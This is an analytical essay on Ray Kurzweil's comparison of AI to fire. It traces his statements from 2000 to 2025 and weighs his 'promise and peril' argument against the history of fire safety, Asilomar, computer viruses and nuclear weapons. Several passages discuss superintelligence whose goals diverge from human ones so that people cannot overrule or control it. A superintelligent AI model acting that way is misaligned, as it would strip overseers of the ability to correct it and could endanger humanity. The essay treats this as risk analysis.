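# Kurzweil's fire analogy for the promise and peril of AI

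## What Kurzweil has said about fire

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has been forecasting the progress of computers since the early 1980s. When people tell him that artificial intelligence frightens them, he often compares it to fire, which kept our ancestors warm and cooked their food but also burned down their villages. The comparison illustrates his view, which he sums up as "promise and peril," that a powerful technology brings benefits and dangers together and that people should keep developing it while they work to control the dangers.

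Kurzweil first became known for his inventions. At a 2017 on-stage conversation held by the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, the host credited him with the first print-to-speech reading machine for blind people and the first synthesiser that could recreate the sound of a grand piano. He later joined Google, where by October 2024 he held the title "Principal Research AI Visionary", according to an interview transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, the LifeArchitect website's collection of his recent talks.

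Kurzweil's best-known forecast, which he has held to since 1999, is that AI will reach human level by 2029. His test for this is a demanding form of the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and cannot tell it from a person. He predicts "the Singularity" for 2045, when people will have enormously multiplied their intelligence by merging with their machines. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his predictions at 86 per cent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

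Kurzweil brought up fire in a 2014 public dispute about the dangers of AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could threaten human civilisation's existence once it surpassed human intelligence, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had voiced similar concerns. A WGBH commentary from the following month, *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), divided the field into optimists, including Kurzweil, and pessimists, who were in the news because a group of prominent thinkers and executives had just signed a statement calling for safeguards.

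Hawking and Musk were describing an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a loss from which civilisation could never recover. They had in mind the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Such a system would not have to be malicious to be dangerous. Bill Gates, in remarks included in a World Science Festival programme on AI, said he saw nothing inherent in superintelligence that would always give it the same goals as ours. If its goals differed, people might be unable to overrule it.

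### The sword before the fire

Kurzweil was worried about technology before he made the fire comparison. He says in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that he was already concerned in the mid-1980s that genetic engineers could turn ordinary microbes into new diseases. He left the subject out of the book he was then writing because he did not want to give anyone the idea. Critics complained that the book ignored the pitfalls of technology, so he tried to cover both the benefits and the dangers in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in 1997 and 1998. That book alarmed the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose article in *Wired* set off the debate over promise and peril.

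In *Promise and Peril* (2000), his reply to Joy, Kurzweil writes, "Technology has always been a double-edged sword," and at the end he adds that it will remain one. He later added fire to this metaphor, but the reply does not mention it. His example is biotechnology, which had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments and would soon let a routine laboratory make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) preserves a remark from *CIO* magazine that also uses the sword without fire, describing it as "empowering both our creative and our destructive natures".

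The eighth chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book does not use the fire analogy, although it is a long treatment of the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (under which he includes AI). He calls technology "a mixed blessing" near the start and a double-edged sword at the close, and in between he mentions Stalin's tanks, the hydrogen bomb, the SARS virus and computer viruses. The chapter is also much blunter than the fire analogy. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom on existential risks, Kurzweil says that "we cannot rely on trial-and-error approaches" to deal with them, although trial and error is presumably how people learned to live with fire. He also writes that there will be "no absolute protection" against AI at or above human level.

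Kurzweil mentioned fire in about 2009, in answers to readers of the website Science Cheerleader. One reader asked whether anyone can really shape a trend that is supposed to be exponential. Kurzweil replied that the growth of information technology would continue "inexorably", but that technology had been double-edged "ever since we developed fire and stone tools", and that a good outcome "is not preordained". He uses fire here only to mean "since the beginning", and mentions neither warmth nor burning. When another reader asked what safeguards he had in mind, he named ethical standards for responsible researchers and a rapid-response system, a kind of technological immune system, against people who mean harm.

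Kurzweil made the comparison more directly in an on-stage interview at DEMO, a technology conference. According to We Blog the World, he told the audience that fire has served good and evil, and that "AI can be as dangerous as fire when put in the wrong hands". In his other versions, fire is an early example of technology in general, and listeners have to apply the lesson to AI themselves. At DEMO he compared fire with AI explicitly and attributed the danger to the people who control the tool. Hawking warned instead about a machine that outgrows the people who control it.

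### The TIME essay of December 2014

Kurzweil answered Hawking and Musk in *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that TIME published on 19 December 2014. He discusses fire in one sentence, at the end of the second of its nine short paragraphs.

The essay opens with the two warnings. Kurzweil then writes that if AI becomes an existential threat, it will not be the first. As a child in the 1950s he sat under his desk during civil-defence drills, and since then humanity has had to face the possibility that a terrorist will create a virus nobody can defend against. He then turns to the double-edged sword, and this time fire illustrates both the benefit and the harm: "since fire kept us warm but also burned down our villages". The "since" may well be left over from the "ever since" of 2009, but most readers will take it to mean "because", which turns a remark about how old the problem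 is into evidence. Within three sentences, the paragraph has also moved from threats that could end civilisation to one that destroyed villages.

Kurzweil does not mention fire in the rest of the essay. He turns first to who has the technology. Films show one or two groups fighting for control of "the AI", but he says that one or two billion people already have AI, and that a child in Africa with a smartphone has better access to knowledge than the US president had twenty years before. He concedes that groups of people will go on fighting one another with AI's help. He takes comfort from the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which he cites for an enormous fall in the rate of death in war over six centuries and a smaller fall in murders. He thinks people believe violence is rising because they are much better informed about what is wrong with the world.

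He then takes the 1975 Asilomar conference as his model for safeguards. It led to safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources). He argues that AI researchers have time to do something similar, because most of them expect human-level AI to take several decades and even his own predicted date was fifteen years away. His concrete proposals are thin. One idea is to define the mission of each AI program clearly and build in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. Encryption may keep out unauthorised users, but it does little about a system that its authorised users can no longer control.

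Kurzweil considers human governance and social institutions the most important thing to work on, ahead of these measures. He ends with what AI is already doing for medicine, clean energy, education and disabled people, mentioning Hawking's synthetic voice. He concludes that we have "a moral imperative to realize this promise while controlling the peril", and says it would not be the first time humanity had done so. The fire sentence is a memorable image but adds very little to the essay's argument, which depends on AI being widely shared, violence declining, the biotechnology guidelines having worked, and there being enough time to prepare.

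### From villages to houses

In a 2016 answer for Singularity University, which he had co-founded in 2008, Kurzweil added cooking to the benefits of fire. The following January he shared a stage with one of the men he had been answering, at the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AI 2017 conference. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held the conference at Asilomar, the Californian venue that had hosted the biologists in 1975. The schedule in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists a talk of his own on the morning of Saturday 7 January, in a session on whether and when human-level AI will arrive.

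That afternoon he joined a panel of nine that included Musk, Bostrom, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and the writer Sam Harris. The physicist Max Tegmark moderated, according to Harris's listing of the debate, *Superintelligence* (2017). The panel discussed what would probably happen, and what its members would like to happen, if researchers succeeded in building human-level AI.

Big Think highlighted a remark by Kurzweil about how such AI would arrive. He said people dismiss each advance as not really AI, and by the time they stop arguing about the real thing they will realise "it's been around for a few years". A point Harris made is more relevant to the TIME essay. He said that anyone who takes comfort from having fifty or a hundred years is assuming they know how long it takes to build such a system safely. Kurzweil's 2014 assurance that "we do have time" depends on the same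 assumption, and his own forecast left far fewer years.

In a September 2017 *Fortune* interview, *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, Lev-Ram (2017) asked Kurzweil about Musk's claim that AI is an existential threat. He began his answer with the sword metaphor and almost the same words about fire as before, with "houses" in place of "villages": "since fire kept us warm but burned down our houses". He then said that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI are all potentially existential risks, but that history shows "we're being helped more than we're being hurt". The fire analogy has a larger role here than in 2014, because it opens his reply to a direct question about human survival and he follows it almost at once with an appeal to the historical balance of good and harm.

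The fullest version dates from the same year, when the host at the Council on Foreign Relations asked how policymakers should think about accelerating technology. "Fire kept us warm, cooked our food, and burned down our houses," Kurzweil said. "These technologies are much more powerful." He then described three phases he thinks people should pass through: delight at the chance to end poverty and disease, alarm at the destructive and even existential risks, and acceptance that progress has to continue while people attend to the peril. He rejected both banning the technology and slowing it down. Later in the conversation he said he expected humanity to make it through but was less confident of avoiding "difficult episodes", and he gave the Second World War, with its fifty million dead, as an example of what technology can make worse.

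Others left out some of this when they repeated the line. Futurism quoted the fire sentence and took Kurzweil to mean that AI should not be considered any more or less of a threat than other advances. That reading is hard to reconcile with what he said next about power. In *Wired*'s edited transcript, *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, the sentence before the one about fire is "Technology is always going to be a double-edged sword". The Council's own transcript has "has always been" instead of "is always going to be", which makes the sentence a statement about the past.

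### Nuclear weapons in place of fire

Kurzweil returned to TIME in June 2024 with *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The title is an old phrase of his, and the closing paragraphs echo his 2014 essay, in places word for word, but the fire analogy is gone. He instead calls AI "inherently dual-use", meaning that it serves both helpful and harmful ends. His example is a drone that brings medicine to a hospital cut off by rain and could later carry a bomb to the same hospital.

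He is also more frank about control than he was ten years earlier. He writes that people will not be able to understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them, and that military powers will have strong reasons to race to build it and to neglect safety. As counterweights, he cites research into making AI systems disclose everything relevant they know, governments' first steps, and market pressure, because users have to accept each advance. He concludes that he is "cautiously optimistic".

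Kurzweil now cites nuclear restraint as a precedent. When he was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war almost inevitable, and he takes its absence as proof that humanity can handle dangerous technologies responsibly. Fire is a different sort of precedent, because people use it every day and put up with the damage, while the achievement with nuclear weapons has been to leave them unused in war since 1945. His earlier book *The Singularity Is Near* also repeats a report that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 per cent. That estimate makes the example look weaker, since avoiding war may have owed as much to luck as to wisdom.

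In March 2025 Kurzweil spoke at MWC, a technology trade show in Barcelona, and did not compare AI to fire or the bomb. According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the risks of AI are real but that AI will also greatly improve our ability to deal with them. The moderator asked why he was so sure that a superintelligence would not turn hostile. Kurzweil said that he was "not totally optimistic", since superpowers could use the technology to control people, but that people had always feared new breakthroughs and the results had been "much more positive" overall. He pointed to life expectancy, which he put at 35 in 1800 and close to 80 now. When the moderator pressed him on whether people would lose control of these systems, he said that online information was becoming more positive and that better methods for solving problems arrive along with the problems. He did not explain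 in either reply how people would stop a system that did not share their goals.

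## The argument the fire comparison makes

Kurzweil has never set out the fire comparison as a formal argument, but he uses it to reach a conclusion, and his other writings supply most of what the one-line version leaves out. Nearly all of it appears in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), which he gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

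1. Powerful technologies both help and harm people.
2. People cannot have the benefits without the dangers.
3. Past technologies helped more than they hurt.
4. People learned to control the harm.
5. So people should go on developing AI, under safeguards.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the first four claims. AI also has to resemble earlier technologies closely enough for their record to be a guide, and stopping has to be worse than going on. Kurzweil argues at length that stopping would be worse, but he mostly assumes the resemblance, and by comparing AI with fire he invites his listeners to assume it too.

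### What the image of fire can support

Fire is good evidence that a technology can both help and harm. It is also a clear case of benefits and dangers that come together, although only in one sense of "together". The sentence gives no reason to accept its claims about balance and control, though listeners may well accept them because they live safely in heated houses.

Kurzweil argues separately that technology's benefits have outweighed its harms. He told Fortune (2017) that it is "very clear that overall human life has gotten better", and in 2000 he asked how many people would really want to go back to the poor, disease-filled lives of two centuries earlier. Few would, but both points concern technology as a whole, and the overall result can be good even if some of the risks taken were very unwise. The historical record is also biased, because anyone alive to read it belongs to a species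 that has survived so far. It would look much the same whether people had been careful or lucky.

One utopian critic complained in 2015 that "double-edged" overstates the harm technology does. Commenters answered that the two edges need not be equal. That is a fair defence of the metaphor, but if the edges can be any size, calling technology double-edged doesn't show whether it does more good than harm. Nor does pointing out that fire both warmed people and burned their villages.

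The fire comparison only hints at whether a dangerous technology can be controlled. Kurzweil puts the burning in the past tense, as if the problem were over, but whether people did learn to control fire is a question for historians. His favourite evidence is the computer virus. In his 2000 reply to Bill Joy, he put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He expected the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and thought it strengthened his case. He argued that people release viruses more freely, and defenders take them less seriously, because they are not deadly. He thought the response to something lethal would be far more intense.

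Kurzweil is probably right about the effort people would make, but that effort might not succeed. In his testimony, he pointed out that a bioterrorist does not need approval from the US drug regulator, while the scientists who develop defences do, and that they cannot ethically test those defences on people. Defenders against biological attacks, the more dangerous case, therefore face restrictions that the software industry never had.

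### Three ways to be inseparable

The claim that people cannot have the benefits without the dangers can mean at least three things, and Kurzweil moves between them.

Fire's heat makes it both useful and dangerous. The heat that cooks dinner can also set the roof alight, and nobody can make a cooking fire that lacks the power to burn. But how much harm fire does depends on what people do with it. They can, for example, build a hearth and keep the thatch away from it.

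Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that users mattered even more than the fire comparison suggests. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters, the two men agreed that technology can do both good and harm, but Dertouzos preferred to compare it to an axe, which can build a house or behead an enemy. He wrote that the angels and devils are in people, so the ratio of good to evil uses matches the ratio of good to evil people and stays fairly constant. This leaves out accidents, such as a careless cook burning down a house. A constant ratio is also less reassuring as tools become more powerful, because a murderer with an engineered virus can do much more damage than one with an axe.

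Dual use is a different kind of connection, because the same body of knowledge serves both ends. Kurzweil's usual example is biotechnology, but the idea is much older than his version. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote that helpful and dangerous methods are so close together that people can never "separate the lions from the lambs". "Never" is too strong, because some pieces of knowledge are much more useful for killing people than for treating them.

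Technologies also depend on one another, so removing one may disable others. Kurzweil introduced this point in his reply to Joy by quoting Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. He called Kaczynski only "one observer" until after the quotation. Kaczynski had written that modern technology is a unified system and that people cannot discard the bad parts and keep the good. His example was medicine, which needs progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, as well as a society rich enough to buy the equipment. Kurzweil thought Kaczynski was right about the "deeply entangled nature of the benefits and risks of technology" but said they differed on the balance between the two.

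Kaczynski and Kurzweil both accept that the good and bad parts of technology are inseparable, but Kaczynski wanted people to renounce the whole system, and Kurzweil wants them to keep it and manage the dangers. Inseparability alone therefore proves little, and the choice between their conclusions depends on whether the benefits are worth the harms. The fire comparison also doesn't help much to explain how the parts of a system depend on each other, because in Kurzweil's sentence the warmth and the burnt villages both come from a single tool.

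### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's answer

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across Kaczynski's argument through Kurzweil. The two men met in a hotel bar in 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of the then-unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was especially troubled by a passage that described people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He learned only on the next page that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, but Joy still saw some merit in the reasoning.

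Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called for relinquishment, giving up a field of research or a technology because it is too dangerous. He had in mind genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and gave two main reasons for treating them differently from earlier technologies. Their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once, and a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, without plutonium or a large factory. Joy did not trust defensive shields because he thought building them would create dangers at least as great. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993.

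Joy also argued from inseparability but reached the opposite conclusion. He thought nuclear technology had been "reasonably separable into commercial and military uses", while the newer fields were not. Kurzweil treats this as a reason to keep a field, since giving it up means losing the benefits. Joy took it as a reason to police the whole field, and he admitted that this would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. When people told him that such worries were nothing new, he replied, "Knowing is not a rationale for not acting." That reply also applies to anyone who mentions fire only to point out that technology has always been dangerous.

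Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real but disagreed with him about how much to give up. Abandoning whole fields, he wrote, would deny treatments to people with cancer, would be "economic suicide", and would drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. In the testimony he went further, saying that giving up nanotechnology would in effect mean giving up all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce.

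Kurzweil's alternative was fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs or practices while the rest of the field continues. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. Under a design called the "Broadcast Architecture", such machines would have to get their instructions from a secure central server, which could block the request.

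The argument about driving research underground is weaker than it looks, because a terrorist who would ignore a ban on nanotechnology would also ignore a ban on one type of nanomachine. The narrow ban does preserve a legitimate field whose researchers can work on defences. Kurzweil's position therefore depends heavily on those defences keeping up with the dangers, and in the testimony he predicts that they will.

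Fine-grained relinquishment is also an important concession, because if engineers can keep useful nanomachines and leave out the ones that copy themselves freely, they can separate at least some of the danger from the benefit. Kurzweil and Joy (2005) even argued together, in *A recipe for destruction*, for making such a separation within the research on a single virus. US government scientists and their university colleagues had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 million people, and the government had published its full genome. Kurzweil and Joy called this "extremely foolish". They proposed publishing particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so deadly, and giving the complete sequence only to scientists who could offer suitable security assurances.

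The equivalent for AI is less clear. In the 2017 interview that Wired published, Kurzweil said that people can ban anthrax and smallpox as weapons because they can get by without them, but that autonomous weapons are a harder case because they are dual-use. He also said that no subroutine will keep an AI benign and that "Intelligence is inherently uncontrollable". If that is true, there may be no dangerous component to leave out. He instead suggested that people practise the values they want future society to have, though he admitted that this strategy was not foolproof.

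In March 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed it in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*. He found the criterion too vague and feared that those who paused would fall behind those who did not. He believed that "a more tailored way" could address the signers' concerns without delaying research in medicine and energy, but he did not say what it was. He had been more specific about nanotechnology, naming designs that engineers should not build. Hibbard (2005) had already criticised this unevenness in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, finding that the book gave detailed defences against the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology but did not treat AI adequately.

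### When one mistake is too many

Later in 2017, Tegmark, who had moderated the Asilomar panel that January, used fire to argue almost the opposite of Kurzweil's point. Davey (2017), in *Transcript*, records him describing a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. Tegmark said that in the past people could win this race by learning from their mistakes: "We invented fire, screwed up, invented the fire extinguisher, done." He gave cars, followed by seat belts and airbags, as another example. He called this "a terrible strategy" for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and eventually superhuman AI, because people might get only one chance.

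Tegmark accepts everything Kurzweil says about fire, including that people learned to control it. He objects that the method they used, trial and error, stops working once an error can be large enough to leave nobody to learn from it. Kurzweil himself supplied the premise when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the new technologies are "much more powerful". In a 2006 lecture, *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, he had similarly said that they would multiply both creative and destructive impulses. Even if they multiply both equally, so that the balance stays favourable, the worst possible error still grows and can eventually reach that size.

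Von Neumann's 1955 essay contains both sides of this disagreement. He was hopeful because humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them, which is close to Kurzweil's appeal to history. But he also wrote that the new technologies affected "the earth as an entity", so people could no longer absorb the shocks by spreading into more territory. Nielsen makes the worry more specific with the idea of a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He says fire is not one, although it must have seemed just as surprising at first. He thinks people will probably discover such recipes one day if science and technology continue under present institutions. Whether a discovery is ruinous can depend on existing defences, which leaves some room for Kurzweil's hopes.

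An example with invented numbers shows how the risk changes when everyone is exposed to the same accident. If 1,000 villages each have an independent 1 per cent chance of burning down in any year, an average of 10 burn each year, and the other 990 can send food and builders and find out what went wrong. This loss is recoverable, meaning that enough people and resources remain to rebuild and learn. If the villages instead form one civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of total loss each year, the expected loss in the first year is still 10 villages. But the civilisation's chance of lasting a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. With separate villages, even if nobody ever rebuilt, the chance of losing all 1,000 within a century would be a decimal point followed by nearly 200 zeros and then a one.

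An average doesn't distinguish these two situations, so a favourable balance of good over harm is not enough to justify going on. The invented risk is also not far above what Kurzweil once implied. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil gave no period, but even odds over a century would mean a steady yearly risk of about 0.7 per cent.

Kurzweil could reply that the risk need not stay constant. If safeguards halved it every ten years, starting from 1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting the century would rise from 37 per cent to about 82 per cent. He could also point out that many AI accidents will be like village fires, which harm some people while the rest learn from them. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on people learning how to prevent an unrecoverable failure by studying smaller ones. That works only if the smaller failures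 happen first and have similar causes.

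## What the history of fire and other technologies shows

With fire, the smaller failures came first. People burned themselves, then their homes, and eventually whole districts of their cities, and each time enough of them survived to rebuild. Fire's history should support Kurzweil's claim that people keep a technology's benefits and learn to control its harm, if any technology's history does.

### The first fires

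The oldest known evidence of people making fire is about 400,000 years old and comes from a disused clay pit at Barnham in Suffolk, England. According to the Natural History Museum's *Groundbreaking discovery shows humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier*, a team led by the British Museum found baked clay, flint handaxes shattered by heat, and two small pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite is rare in the area, so the fire-makers probably brought it with them. The team spent four years ruling out a wildfire. The previous oldest evidence, from northern France, was 50,000 years old.

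People used fire long before they could make it. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, examined small animal bones from a layer between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old, deep inside a South African cave. They tested 32 white and grey bones with two independent methods, and both identified every one as burnt. Wildfires don't reach that far into a cave, so early humans must have carried the fire in, probably after collecting it from burning grassland.

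The anthropologist Richard Wrangham has made the best-known case that cooking shaped human evolution. Modern people cannot survive on raw wild food, and the weak jaws and small teeth of early humans suggest that they couldn't either. But archaeologists have found few traces of fire from before 400,000 years ago, and Wrangham conceded in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic* (2017) that no account yet fits all the evidence. One critical paper, *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, argues that brains began to grow before people controlled fire. The new Wonderwerk dates narrow that gap, but the bones came from owl pellets on the cave floor, not from a cooked meal.

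Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025), in *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, think preserving meat and protecting it from predators gave early humans better reasons than cooking to keep a fire going. They estimate that hunting large animals brought in about 16,000 calories an hour and that cooking the meat added only about 1,200. A hippopotamus could feed 25 people for 22 days if they stopped the meat from rotting and kept predators away, and smoke and flames help with both. The hunting figure comes from just eight modern records of hunts with bows or spears, so it is very rough.

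Kurzweil's argument holds whichever account of fire's benefits is right, because each describes a large benefit. Wrangham's point about raw food matters more. If people can no longer live without cooking, they came to depend on fire, and could no longer give it up, long before Joy worried about their dependence on machines.

Fire also injured people from the start. Cuddihy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Burn Selection*, report that burns killed more than 180,000 people worldwide in 2004, and they argue that burns have shaped human evolution. They found signs of positive selection in the human line in at least nine of 94 genes involved in the response to burns. That is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent of genes generally. The idea is new and the sample is small. But if it is correct, people adapted to fire partly because those who healed badly left fewer descendants, which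 is a different process from the learned control of peril that Kurzweil has in mind.

For most of this history there were no villages to burn down. That danger appeared when people began to build permanent houses of timber and thatch close together, because the same fire could now destroy much more.

### London after 1666

London's history shows how people reduced city fires and how long it took. The Great Fire destroyed 13,200 houses in four days in September 1666 and left 70,000 to 80,000 people homeless, according to the University of Oxford's *Facing up to catastrophe*. Fewer than ten deaths were recorded.

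Parliament passed a Rebuilding Act the following February. The Act (*An Act for rebuilding the Citty of London*, British History Online) required outside walls of brick or stone, set the thickness of the walls between neighbouring houses, and let the city appoint surveyors to enforce the rules. A builder who broke the rules and would not agree to fix the house could be jailed without bail, or the aldermen could have the house pulled down. The Act also let judges cap the price of bricks and let the city sell plots that their owners left empty for too long.

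Very little of this was new. The early Stuart kings had issued similar building rules, but the new ones had "real teeth", according to the University of Oxford account. London was also relatively late by European standards, according to the Heritage of London Trust's *Legal changes*. Londoners already knew that brick was safer than timber, but they enforced the rule only after the fire destroyed about 85 per cent of the area inside the city walls.

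Builders completed about 6,000 houses by the end of 1670, but rebuilding the whole burnt area took nearly 50 years, according to the Museum of London. Fire insurance took 14 years to appear. *How the Great Fire of London created insurance* (Read, 2016) traces it to a company Nicholas Barbon set up in 1680, and reports that one London house in ten was insured by 1690. By 1700 the insurers had realised that putting out fires would probably cost them less than paying for new houses, and they began to hire their own firefighters. Ten of these private brigades merged in 1833, according to the London Fire Brigade's *Early insurance brigades*.

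Firefighting became a public service only after another disaster. In June 1861 a fire broke out in the riverside warehouses at Tooley Street and burned for two weeks. According to the London Fire Brigade's *The Tooley Street fire*, it spread quickly because someone had left the iron fire doors open. James Braidwood, the head of the merged brigade, had recommended keeping them shut, and he died when a warehouse wall fell on him. The next year, the insurers told the government they could no longer be responsible for the city's fire safety. London's public fire brigade began work on 1 January 1866, almost two centuries after the Great Fire.

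Modern figures are more encouraging. Annual fire deaths in England fell from 755, the highest since records began in 1981, to 251 in the year to March 2019, according to the UK government's *An in-depth review of fire-related fatalities and severe casualties in England*. Bryant and Preston (2017), in *Focus on trends in fires and fire-related fatalities*, list likely causes of the more recent decline, including smoke alarms, fire-resistant furniture, less smoking and the replacement of chip pans by oven chips, but say the available data cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Safety work clearly caused some of the decline, but some happened because people changed their habits for other reasons.

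The decline has also stalled. The Fire Risk Assessment Network, a company that analyses the official data, reports 254 deaths for the year to March 2026, almost the same as seven years earlier. And old protections can lapse. In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding on Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people, 350 years after Parliament ordered Londoners to build their outside walls of brick or stone.

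Kurzweil's premise that people have learned to control fire is broadly true of house fires in a rich country. But people achieved that control over centuries, often by enforcing rules they already had, and usually after a disaster. They could take that long because the losses were recoverable.

### The harm from fires that stay in the hearth

Kurzweil's phrase "burned down our villages" covers only fires that get out of control. A contained cooking fire still fills the room with smoke. The World Health Organization attributes around three million deaths a year to household air pollution, roughly sixteen times the number of burn deaths that Cuddihy and colleagues give for 2004. Much of the harm falls on women, who do most of the cooking, and on the small children they keep near them.

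Richer countries solved most of this problem by replacing the open flame with gas and electricity. Kurzweil could fairly count that as a newer technology repairing the damage done by an older one. But these replacements have existed for a long time without reaching everyone who needs them. At least 700 million people still live in close daily contact with open fire, as Cuddihy and colleagues point out, at least 400,000 years after people learned to make it.

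Another kind of damage is global warming, caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. The World Meteorological Organization put the global average temperature in 2025 at about 1.44°C above the average for 1850 to 1900, after about 1.55°C in 2024. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet. People have had that warning for 130 years and are still adding carbon dioxide to the air.

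Household smoke and global warming both come from people using fire as they intended, and both do their damage gradually. That makes them hard to control by the methods that worked in London. An insurer hires firefighters because it has to pay if the house burns, but a power station doesn't have to pay for a flood that its emissions help cause in another country forty years later. The people who suffer most from warming include many who burned very little fuel and some who are not yet born. Kurzweil's sentence leaves out this gradual damage, which is probably the largest harm that fire has done.

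### Biotechnology since Asilomar

The 1975 Asilomar conference is a better precedent for Kurzweil than fire. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017, he called it "a good model for how to proceed" and said that abuse of biotechnology had so far harmed no one, "either accidentally or intentionally".

That was not true. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had been managing an inherited liver disorder with diet and medication. Researchers gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and his immune system reacted so violently that he died four days later. The US Food and Drug Administration found that the team had broken the trial's rules and had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The death counts against Kurzweil's claim even if a medical trial is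 not an "abuse" of biotechnology, because he explicitly included accidents and this one involved broken safety rules.

A narrower version of his claim is much stronger. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the Asilomar meeting, wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless recombinant DNA experiments since then had endangered public health. The scientists had also acted before anything went wrong, which Londoners did not do with fire. They paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed at Asilomar in February 1975 to match containment to the estimated risk, in some cases by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the evidence came in.

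The good record doesn't prove that the guidelines prevented a disaster. The dangers turned out to be smaller than people feared in 1975, so the rules may never have faced a serious test. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then building a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of the 1972 convention that Joy later held up as a model, and in 1979 anthrax leaking from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The leak involved conventional microbiology rather than gene-splicing, but it shows how much a voluntary agreement among researchers can miss. Scientists did discuss weapons when they returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary.

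Kurzweil told the Council that the guidelines need constant revision as the technology becomes more sophisticated, and that nobody can cross biotechnology "off our list". Asilomar is good evidence that experts can agree on precautions early, but weaker evidence about what happens when a government or a company has a strong reason to ignore them.

### Computer viruses

Kurzweil offered computer viruses as "a test case" in 2000. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they lived in, he wrote, but an "immune system" had evolved and was largely effective. He estimated that the damage came to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit, but gave no calculation.

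A later attack allows a rough check of Kurzweil's limit. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. That is a tenth of one per cent of $10 trillion, which was about an eighth of the world's economic output that year. If computers and networks were worth at least $10 trillion, which seems plausible, the damage would just about fit within the limit. Other kinds of cybercrime would add a great deal to the total, but nobody has a reliable figure for them.

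His assumption that malicious software rarely kills has held up less well. In 2024 a ransomware attack disrupted blood testing at several London hospitals, and one of them later confirmed that the delays had contributed to a patient's death. Still, Kurzweil was right that the networks have survived. They survived because victims could restore their files from backups and engineers could study each attack and repair the flaw it had used. That worked at least while engineers could keep up with the supply of new flaws, which AI has now greatly increased. Computer viruses are therefore another case in which people learned from damage they could undo.

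### Nuclear weapons and the decline of violence

Nuclear weapons are the only one of Kurzweil's precedents in which a single failure could have been on the scale that worries Hawking and Musk. Efforts to control them have had some success, with the world's stockpile falling from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But there have also been some very narrow escapes. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided on little more than a hunch that it was a false alarm.

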